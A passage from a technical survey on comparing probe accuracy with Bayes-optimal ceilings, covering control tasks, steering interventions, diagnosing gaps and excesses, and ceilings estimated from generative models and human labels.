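Probes on the untrained transformer do about as well as probes on the trained one, and probes on the four-token history do at least as well in every setting. Recent tokens matter most for the posterior in these processes, and activations still contain some information about those tokens when the weights are random. The probes therefore provide no good evidence that training created a representation of the posterior, although the trained networks predict almost optimally.

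In the hard setting, comparing a probe's accuracy with the 38.0% ceiling reveals little. The study's transition probabilities imply that always guessing the most common state would be right about 36% of the time over a 40-token sequence, so even a probe that found nothing would come within two points of the ceiling.

Training did affect how the activations were organized. The study grouped them into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states and counted how often each cluster followed another. It then compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. In the medium setting, the average KL divergence was 0.221 for trained networks and 0.271 for untrained ones. In the easy setting, the averages were 0.114 and 0.120, a difference that could be due to chance.

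Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, express the effect of training as the share of the remaining room for improvement that training fills. They use R², which has a maximum of 1 for their labels. For accuracy, the ceiling takes the place of that maximum:

(trained accuracy − untrained accuracy) / (ceiling − untrained accuracy).

If a probe on five-toss strings scores 78.4% before the network is trained and 82.0% after, training has closed 3.6 of the 5.3 points between the untrained score and the ceiling, or 68%. This measure is most useful when the probe cannot do the inference on its own. For the two sources that differ only in whether a pair of tosses matches, a linear probe on the raw tosses can reach only 70%, and a network could add up to 20 points by computing the match.

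### Control tasks when the ceiling is known

Probing an untrained network tests how much training contributes, and a control task tests how much the probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a fixed random tag, and a probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random tags. For parts of speech, selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for a neural network probe with 1,000 hidden units. Cutting the hidden units to ten raised the second probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

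Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were more accurate on the first layer of the language model ELMo (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 points, compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer has a small accuracy advantage because word identities are easier to read there.

The ceiling is the same for every probe on a given task, so reaching it doesn't show whether a probe memorized the answers. For the 32 five-toss strings, a lookup table and a probe that reads a well-organized posterior can both score 83.7%. A control task can separate them, but it needs its own ceiling. If each string has a fixed random label, a classifier given the string can always predict the label, so the control's ceiling is 100%. The lookup table would have a selectivity of 83.7 − 100 = −16.3 points, which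 is negative because only the real task has unavoidable errors. Dividing each score's margin above chance by the ceiling's margin above chance avoids this problem, and the lookup table then gets 100% on both tasks.

For words, Hewitt and Liang calculate the control's ceiling as the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. By the same reasoning, random labels for whole strings of 25 tosses are useless as a control. With 10,000 training strings, fewer than 1% of test strings also occurred in training, so no probe could score much above 50%, and even a probe that can memorize a lot would look selective. The random label can instead depend on the last five tosses, which have only 32 patterns.

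*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to a different shortcut, a hidden state's position in the reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state into a model will succeed, which depends partly on that position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, to measure how much position alone can explain. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control.

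Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, which can make the control much simpler than the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Its prompting method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. Random labels are easier for any probe to learn when the input's identity is easy to read from the activations, so control accuracy depends on both the probe and the activations.

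### Readable information that the network does not use

Darade and Thorat trained transformers to extract the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. Each prompt contains N, B and D, and the correct answer is ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B. In base 16, for example, the digits of 255 at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases absent from their training data.

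The formula suggests computing the power B^D, dividing N by it, rounding down and taking the remainder. The prompt determines each of these quantities, so the ceiling for a probe's R² is 1. Linear probes reached 1.00 for the power, 0.96 for the quotient before and after rounding, and 0.94 for the final answer, while a linear regression on N, B and D reached at most 0.50. The power and the quotients were easiest to read at the token for D. This could mean that the network computes the quotient at that token and passes it on to the tokens where it writes the answer.

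To test this, the researchers ran the network on one prompt but replaced what the answer tokens receive from the D token with what they would receive in another prompt, the donor. If the answer tokens receive the quotient from the D token, a donor with a different N should change the answer. But when the donor differed only in N or only in B, the network gave the original answer 100% of the time. When the donor differed only in D, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The D token therefore passes on the digit position, although the quotient can also be decoded from its activations. The researchers also searched for the connections the network needs and found that N, B and D mostly reach the answer tokens by separate routes.

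The network may still compute the quotient, perhaps at the answer tokens, where Darade and Thorat did not work out its calculation. They found that a probe could read the quotients fairly well before the network was trained. Training achieved at most 33% of the remaining possible improvement for the quotients, compared with 98% for the power and 89% for the final answer.

When the generating process is known, one can also calculate how a successful intervention should change the network's output. In the two-coin example, the probability of another head is 0.3 + 0.4 × the posterior for coin A. If an edit to the activations changes the represented posterior from 0.30 to 0.70, the network's predicted probability of another head should rise from 0.42 to 0.58.

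*Pretty Linear Liars* applies this test to the transformer trained on the three-state Mess3 process. It makes the smallest edit that gets a probe to output a chosen posterior, then compares the network's next-token probabilities with the exact ones for that posterior. The probes are fitted by ordinary least squares, which minimizes only the prediction error, and by ridge regression, which also penalizes large weights. The reference method is Distributed Alignment Search, which looks for directions in the activations by how well interventions along them work. Both error columns show mean squared errors.

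| Method | Decoding error | Steering error | Variance along its directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The least-squares probe decoded the posterior 42 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but its steering error was 110 times larger. The least-squares probe also decoded better on held-out sequences, so overfitting does not explain its larger steering error.

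The reason is in the formula for a probe's weight along a principal direction of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the strength of the ridge penalty and n is the number of examples. With no penalty, λ is zero, so a direction with almost no variance can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. A probe with enormous weights needs only a minute edit to change its own output, and the edit hardly affects the network's. One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Such a small variance could be little more than rounding error.

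The ridge probe's edits mostly had the right effect, so the failed steering does not show that the network ignores the posterior. It shows that the probe with the highest R² can point to the wrong place in the activations. The study therefore recommends choosing the ridge penalty by steering error. It found a similar pattern for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where steering with least squares was no better than leaving the activations alone. However, the Mess3 result can't establish that the network tracks hidden states separately from its forecast, because the posterior and the forecast are linearly equivalent in that process and the study edited the activations just before the output.

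Deleting a probe's direction can also mislead. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of activations that store the same label twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first number, deleting that number disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking bracket depth, probes refitted after this kind of deletion recovered the original accuracy, so a drop in the network's performance, or the lack of one, didn't show whether the network needed the information.

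Jiang instead keeps deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the loss of task accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this removed 71% and 89% of relative task accuracy, while the random deletions removed under 3%. The test still misses information that only a nonlinear probe can read.

Other interventions also suggest that the posterior causally affects the models' predictions. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, steering and patching the directions the probes found left the models' predictions about as accurate as before, while inserting an unrelated posterior made them much less accurate. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) inserted beliefs from another sequence into a transformer trained on interacting agents, one agent at a time, and compared its predictions with the exact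 predictions for the new combination of beliefs. It concludes that the transformer learned how beliefs determine the next token instead of memorizing cases.

These experiments need controls too. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* replaced an activation with the average for a chosen hidden state and measured how far the output was from that state's symbol probabilities. In the medium setting, the KL divergence fell from 0.385 to 0.188 with the right state's average and was 0.394 with a wrong one. In the hard setting, it fell from 0.0393 to 0.0223 with the right state's average, but a wrong one did almost as well, at 0.0228. Without the wrong-state control, the improvement in the hard setting would have looked like evidence that the network used the state.

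### Below the ceiling

The gap between a probe's accuracy and the ceiling combines information missing from the representation, information the probe can't extract, and estimation error. An incorrect ceiling can also produce a gap.

| Possible explanation | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | The paired confidence interval includes zero, and the gap vanishes on a larger test set |
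| Too little training data or poor optimization | The score rises with more examples, or the probe also falls short when it receives the exact log-posteriors |
| A probe family that is too simple | A more flexible probe on the same activations scores higher on new data |
| Evidence stored elsewhere | A probe on another layer or position, or on several together, closes the gap |
| Evidence the network discarded | Inputs with different best guesses have identical or nearly identical activations |
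| Evidence the network had no reason to keep | The network's own predictions are optimal, and the gap shrinks after training on a task that needs the evidence |
| A shortcut or an approximation | The probe's errors are concentrated where the shortcut and the optimal rule disagree |
| A ceiling that is too high | The optimal rule also falls short when it receives only the visible inputs and the actual test labels |

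Several of these can be true at once. For example, a network might use a shortcut because the remaining evidence would hardly improve its predictions, which can happen whenever its task doesn't require the full posterior.

A table showing which strings a probe and the optimal rule disagree on can distinguish between explanations that predict the same score. Suppose a probe scores 78.4% on five-toss strings. If it follows the majority of the first three tosses, it disagrees with the optimal rule on only six of the 32 strings, such as heads-heads-tails-tails-tails. A probe that reverses the optimal answer at random 7.9% of the time would have the same accuracy, but its disagreements would occur on all kinds of strings, including five heads in a row.

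The network's own forecasts provide another check. For the two coins, one can recover the posterior for coin A that a forecast implies:

posterior = (forecast of heads − 0.3) / 0.4.

If a network forecasts heads with a probability above one half, its implied guess is A. If these guesses reach the 83.7% ceiling after five tosses, the final activations must contain enough evidence to reach it, because the network computes the forecast from them. If a probe on those activations scores lower, the shortfall is due to the probe. This check works only when the forecast determines the best guess. The forecast does not determine it if, for example, the hidden state is about to change at random. Even if a network forecasts poorly, its activations may still contain the evidence.

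### Above the ceiling

On new data, no probe's expected accuracy can exceed a correctly calculated ceiling. When a score does exceed the ceiling, the cause is sampling error, label leakage, a mismatch in the prior, duplicated data or a wrong likelihood. A wrong list of visible inputs has the same effect as leakage. The researcher should find out which of these applies before drawing conclusions about the network.

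Sampling error is the simplest explanation to check when a probe scores above the ceiling. THEIA's 91.1%, for example, was about one standard error above its ceiling. Because the generating process is known, one can generate a larger test set, run the same probe on it without refitting, and compare it with the optimal rule on the same inputs. Trying many probes on one test set and reporting the best makes a score above the ceiling by chance more likely. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) treats a test error below the estimated Bayes error as a strong sign of overfitting to the test set.

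A mismatch in the prior can produce an excess that survives a larger test set. Suppose each string has four tosses, and the researcher compares the probe with the ceiling for balanced data, 78.4%. By mistake, 60% of the strings in both the training and test sets come from coin A. With two heads and two tails, the tosses favor neither coin, so the best guess is now A. This rule is right on 91.63% of the strings from A and 65.17% of those from B, for an overall accuracy of

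0.6 × 0.9163 + 0.4 × 0.6517 = 81.0%.

A probe that learned the rule would score 81.0% and appear to beat the ceiling by 2.6 points. On 10,000 test strings, this is more than six standard errors, so luck can't plausibly explain it. But the correct ceiling for these data is also 81.0%. Counting the labels reveals the mistake, and so does the probe's balanced accuracy of 78.4%, the average of 91.63% and 65.17%.

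With five tosses, the same imbalance leaves the ceiling at 83.7%, because ties are impossible and odds of 60 to 40 are too weak to outweigh even a three-to-two split. The same error in the label frequencies can therefore produce an apparent violation of the ceiling at one number of tosses but not at another.

Duplicated data matter most when inputs rarely repeat by chance. With 25 tosses and heads probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the ceiling is 54.0%. Suppose that 10% of the test examples are copies of training examples, labels included. A probe that memorized those labels and was optimal on everything else would score 0.9 × 54.0% + 0.1 × 100% = 58.6%. The excess would disappear on newly generated strings. Strings that match by chance are not a problem if the experimenter drew their labels independently.

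A wrong likelihood produces a wrong ceiling but doesn't change the probe's score. For example, if the code assumes heads probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, it will compute a ceiling of 76.5% for five tosses. The best rule is still a majority vote, which is right 83.7% of the time on data from the actual coins. Comparing the average largest posterior with the fraction of correct guesses reveals the error without a probe.

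If the optimal rule performs as expected and the label frequencies are right, leakage is the most likely explanation. We can test for it directly with the exact posteriors. Suppose a probe is right on 85.0% of 10,000 five-toss strings, but the posteriors give its guesses an expected accuracy of 83.5%. For these strings, randomness in the labels gives a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points. The difference of 1.5 points is over four standard errors, so the probe is probably getting information about the coin from something other than the tosses. The source might be a symbol that differs between the coins, or a preprocessing step that treats their strings differently.

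Another way to look for leakage is to check whether adding activations improves a probe that already receives the exact posterior. But a badly chosen training checkpoint can produce false gains. Even with checkpoints chosen by cross-entropy, this comparison missed a real signal of about 0.005 nats in all 40 trials in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. A permutation test, which compared the real signals with randomly reassigned ones, detected it in 21 of them.

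When the process is known, a researcher can build a similar test by redrawing the labels. They keep all the inputs and activations, draw new labels from the exact posteriors, then refit and score the probe. Without leakage or duplicates, the original labels are another draw from the same distribution, so the probability that the original score is higher than the scores from all of 79 redraws is at most 1 in 80.

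## Using a generative model with exact likelihoods when the real process is unknown

All the ceilings so far come from processes with known probabilities, but nobody can write down the probability of a photograph of a shoe or a film review. A researcher can instead train a generative model, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. If the model's exact probability of producing a given example under each label can be calculated, the model can serve as the generating process. The researcher samples a new labeled dataset from it, computes the posterior probability of each label for every example, and averages the largest posterior from each example. The resulting ceiling is exact for the synthetic data but holds for the real data only as far as the model reproduces them.

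### Normalizing flows for images

*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses normalizing flows as generative models of images with exact likelihoods. A flow draws a random vector z from a simple distribution and turns it into an image x = T(z), where T is an invertible neural network. In the paper's flows, z is normally distributed with a different mean for each class, and all classes share the same covariance and the same network T.

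The likelihood of an image is

p(x|k) = q(z|k) / |det J(z)|, with z = T⁻¹(x).

Here q(z|k) is the normal density for class k, and |det J(z)| is the factor by which T scales volume near z. This factor is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, and the image has the same posteriors as z. If z were a single number, doubling it would halve all the class densities but leave their ratios unchanged. An invertible map therefore doesn't change the Bayes error.

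The ceiling for color images of 3,072 numbers is thus the same as the ceiling for the corresponding normal distributions. With two equally frequent classes, the earlier formula for normally distributed measurements applies. For more classes, Theisen and colleagues used numerical integration. They could change the difficulty by multiplying the standard deviations by a "temperature" τ. If the means of two equally frequent classes are two standard deviations apart at τ = 1, the ceiling is 84.1%. It rises to 97.7% at τ = 0.5 and falls to 69.1% at τ = 2.

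They trained image classifiers on 60,000 synthetic images at each temperature τ. On synthetic versions of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a large convolutional network came close to the ceiling for τ below 0.5 but fell clearly short for τ above 1. On synthetic handwritten digits (MNIST), a smaller network was near the ceiling for τ below 1.

The flows were a less reliable guide to the real images. The table compares the flows' Bayes errors at τ = 1 with the lowest published errors that Theisen and colleagues cite for the real datasets.

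| Dataset | Bayes error of the flow | Lowest published error on real images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 2.46% | 0.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST by class (letters and digits) | 16.4% | 24.0% |

In six of the study's eleven datasets, the published classifier had a lower error than the minimum (Bayes) error estimated from the flow. On CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, the difference is about 14 standard errors, so the flow's accuracy ceiling is almost certainly too low for the real images. Theisen and colleagues suspect that the flow had too few training images for CIFAR-10. The estimates work better for ranking datasets by difficulty. Among the six datasets that the flows fitted best, Bayes error and published error gave the same ranking.

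### Transformers for particle jets

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider study jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce after a collision. Jet tagging means identifying the kind of particle a jet came from. Simulators can produce realistic jets, but physicists can't calculate the probability of a given jet, so they don't know how good a tagger could be.

Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, trained one transformer on 10 million simulated jets from top quarks and another on 10 million ordinary quark and gluon jets (QCD jets). They sorted the particles in each jet by momentum and binned their measurements, turning each jet into a sequence of tokens. The probability each transformer assigns to a jet is the product of its next-token probabilities. They had first tried a diffusion model, but its probabilities were not precise enough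 to guarantee an optimal classifier.

They then trained several modern taggers on 10 million synthetic jets of each kind. When the threshold was set to keep half of the top jets, the best taggers let through about one QCD jet in 550, while the likelihood ratio let through one in 3,300. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no classifier can let through fewer QCD jets than the likelihood ratio while keeping the same share of top jets.

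This gap would almost disappear in an accuracy score, because at that threshold the two classifiers' accuracies on balanced data are 74.91% and 74.98%. When a probe must rarely raise false alarms, researchers should therefore compare its false-positive rate, as well as its accuracy, with the optimum.

Increasing the training set from 1 million to 10 million jets per class helped only a little. When Geuskens and colleagues gave a tagger only the first one or two particles of each jet, it performed optimally, but with more than five it began to fall short of the optimum. They concluded that current taggers fail to capture the full complexity of jets.

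### Was the jet ceiling too high?

Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, dispute this conclusion. They found an even larger gap with their own transformer. But when they used flow matching, which generates jets from continuous measurements instead of tokens, the optimal classifier rejected less than twice as many QCD jets as a trained tagger. Both generators were trained on the same simulated jets, so at least one of the ceilings had to be wrong for those jets.

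The transformer was tested by training it on samples from the flow-matching model, whose likelihoods can be calculated. The transformer's ceiling was far above the true ceiling for those samples, while ordinary taggers' accuracy was close to the true ceiling. The transformer can therefore create a large gap between the taggers' accuracy and the ceiling where hardly any exists.

Pang and colleagues suspect overfitting. When they trained transformers on fewer jets, the optimal rejection rate rose by orders of magnitude, while a tagger's performance on the generated jets changed much less. A generator that partly memorizes its training examples gives each class its own detailed quirks. The optimal classifier can use all of these quirks because it has the exact likelihoods, but a tagger can hardly learn them from a limited sample.

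Small errors in the generator matter most when the classes are already well separated. Pang and colleagues illustrate this with two classes, signal and background, that follow ten-dimensional normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in every coordinate. The accuracy ceiling is 94.3%, and the best classifier that correctly identifies half of the signal examples mistakes about one in 1,300 background examples for signal. If a generator shifts each mean outward by 0.1 in every coordinate, the ceiling rises to 97.1% and the false-positive rate falls to about one in 13,500. Yet an optimal classifier could tell the original distribution from the shifted one only 56.3% of the time.

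A generator can pass a realism test and still give a misleading ceiling. Pang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell generated jets from the generator's training data, and measured their success by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUCs were 0.56 and 0.60 for the transformer and 0.67 and 0.77 for flow matching, so the transformer looked more realistic relative to its own binned data. But in the test with known likelihoods, a trained classifier reached an AUC of only 0.56 on top jets, while the optimal classifier reached 0.64, so the trained classifier had missed part of the transformer's error.

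The flow-matching ceiling may be wrong too. The model could have blurred real differences between top and QCD jets, and Pang and colleagues say they can't rule this out. Koller and Reyes-González (2026), in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, extended the original method to jets from W, Z and Higgs bosons and found much smaller gaps. They suggest that these jets contain less information for a tagger to miss. But these jets also resemble QCD jets more closely, so errors in the generator should inflate the ceiling less, which could also explain the smaller gaps. They found no sign of conventional overfitting in the training curves they show, but they don't claim a definitive value for the limit.

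### How generator errors change the ceiling

A generator that learns the wrong probabilities for the two coins has the same effect as a wrong likelihood in the code. If the learned probabilities are too close together, the ceiling is too low, and a perfect probe on real tosses will score above it. If they are too far apart, the ceiling is too high, and the same probe will score below it. For example, if the generator learns 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, the ceiling for five tosses is 89.6%, about 6 points above the probe's accuracy.

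Memorization can have a much larger effect. If each coin's generator memorized its training strings, and those strings were long enough to rarely repeat, the two generators would have almost no strings in common. The ceiling computed from them would then be close to 100%, even if the coins were nearly identical.

A generator that is too simple can instead make the ceiling too low. In the earlier example, the second toss matches the first 90% of the time for one source and 10% of the time for the other. Each toss is fair on its own, so a generator that treats the tosses as independent would learn two fair tosses for both sources. Its ceiling would be 50% instead of 90%.

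If labels are equally frequent, the ceiling computed from the generator differs from the real ceiling by at most the average, over labels, of the total variation distance between the real distribution and the generator's. This is because replacing one distribution with the other changes any classifier's accuracy on a label by at most the distance for that label.

Theisen and colleagues wanted a bound of this kind, but it is hard to use in practice. If a language model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the minimum for real text, the KL divergence over 100 tokens is 1 nat, and Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation distance of up to 0.71. The ceiling could then be off by as much as 71 percentage points. Researchers also can't measure this excess loss directly, because they don't know the minimum for real text.

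### A proposed design for language models

The same method could provide a ceiling for probes on text. The design below is a proposal, not a published experiment, although its parts are familiar. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) gives the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities, and *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (2025) describes a classifier that scores a text under each class and picks the most likely class. The most similar published work may be *ProbabilityBench*, but its memos come from simulated worlds with hand-specified probabilities, not from language models.

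1. Train one language model per label, for example one on positive film reviews and one on negative reviews. These are the generators.
2. Pick a generator at random and sample a text of fixed length from it. Record which generator it was as the label.
3. Add up the log-probabilities of the text's tokens under every generator. These totals are the log-likelihoods needed for a Monte Carlo estimate of the ceiling.
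4. Give the same texts to another language model, and train a probe on its activations to predict the label.

The label identifies which model generated the text, not the text's sentiment. The model trained on positive reviews may sometimes write a negative one, and the ceiling already reflects this.

The scores must be computed from the same probabilities used for sampling. Many text-generation tools adjust the temperature or exclude improbable tokens, which changes the distribution. If the scores ignore these settings, the ceiling will be wrong. Excluding tokens can also make the task too easy, because a single token that one generator could not have produced is enough to show that the text came from the other.

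Different token sequences can spell the same text, so if the second model retokenizes the text, it may not receive all the information the scores were based on. The ceiling is then still a valid upper limit, but it may be higher than any probe can reach. Using the same tokens for all the models avoids this problem.

Long texts would push the ceiling too close to 100% to be informative. If each token contributes 0.1 nats of evidence for the correct generator on average, and the total is roughly normally distributed with variance equal to twice its mean, the ceiling is about 84% for 20 tokens and 99% for 100. The researcher could make longer texts harder to classify by mixing the two generators' next-token probabilities before sampling, which keeps the likelihoods exact.

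A gap between the probe and this ceiling would be real for the synthetic texts, but it might consist of quirks of the generators that the second model was not trained to represent. Training a classifier directly on the texts would show how much of the evidence is easy to learn. The researcher could also repeat Pang and colleagues' test by training new generators on the synthetic texts and comparing their ceiling with the known one. If the new ceiling is much higher, the original generators probably also exaggerate the differences between real positive and negative reviews.

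### Estimating the Bayes error from human labels

One can also estimate the ceiling for real data without a generator, by asking people how uncertain the labels are. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* does this for two classes. The method averages the probability of the less likely label over the dataset and doesn't require the inputs. It needs exact probabilities, but researchers usually substitute the share of annotators who chose each label.

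Having few annotators makes the estimated ceiling too high on average. For heads-heads-tails, the true minimum error is 0.30. Suppose three "annotators" each draw a label from the exact posterior. They split two to one 63% of the time, which gives an error estimate of 1/3, and otherwise they all agree, which gives zero. The average estimate is 0.21, so the ceiling for this string appears to be 79% instead of 70%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this bias never goes the other way and shows that it can be small. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per image, it is at most 0.28 percentage points.

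Annotators who are less certain than the evidence warrants make the ceiling too low. The people who relabeled CIFAR-10 to create CIFAR-10H saw shrunken images, whereas the original labels came partly from the search terms used to find the full-size images. A Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, had a lower error on the original labels than the minimum estimated from the new labels. This was possible because the estimate applied to a different set of labels. On labels drawn from the CIFAR-10H annotators, the classifier's error was equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

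A probe scored against the majority vote of several annotators can legitimately exceed a ceiling calculated for single annotators' labels. If 70% of annotators would call a comment angry, the best possible accuracy is 70% for predicting one annotator's label but 83.7% for predicting the majority vote of five.

Ushio and colleagues also warn that uncertain labels can be well calibrated and still give the wrong Bayes error. If two equally frequent classes never overlap, assigning 0.5 to every input is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 50% instead of zero. They recommend isotonic calibration, which preserves the order of the annotators' probabilities while fitting them to actual labels. With enough data, this gives the correct Bayes error, provided that the annotators ranked the inputs correctly.

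With only a few labels per text, the estimated ceiling may depend mostly on the statistical method. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labeled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. With emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated accuracy ceiling ranged from 60.9% to 74.2% depending on the method. The study's estimates of the unavoidable share of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. Inoshita treats a classifier that clearly beats the ceiling as a warning that the estimate is wrong, the test labels have leaked, or the ceiling and the classifier refer to different kinds of label.
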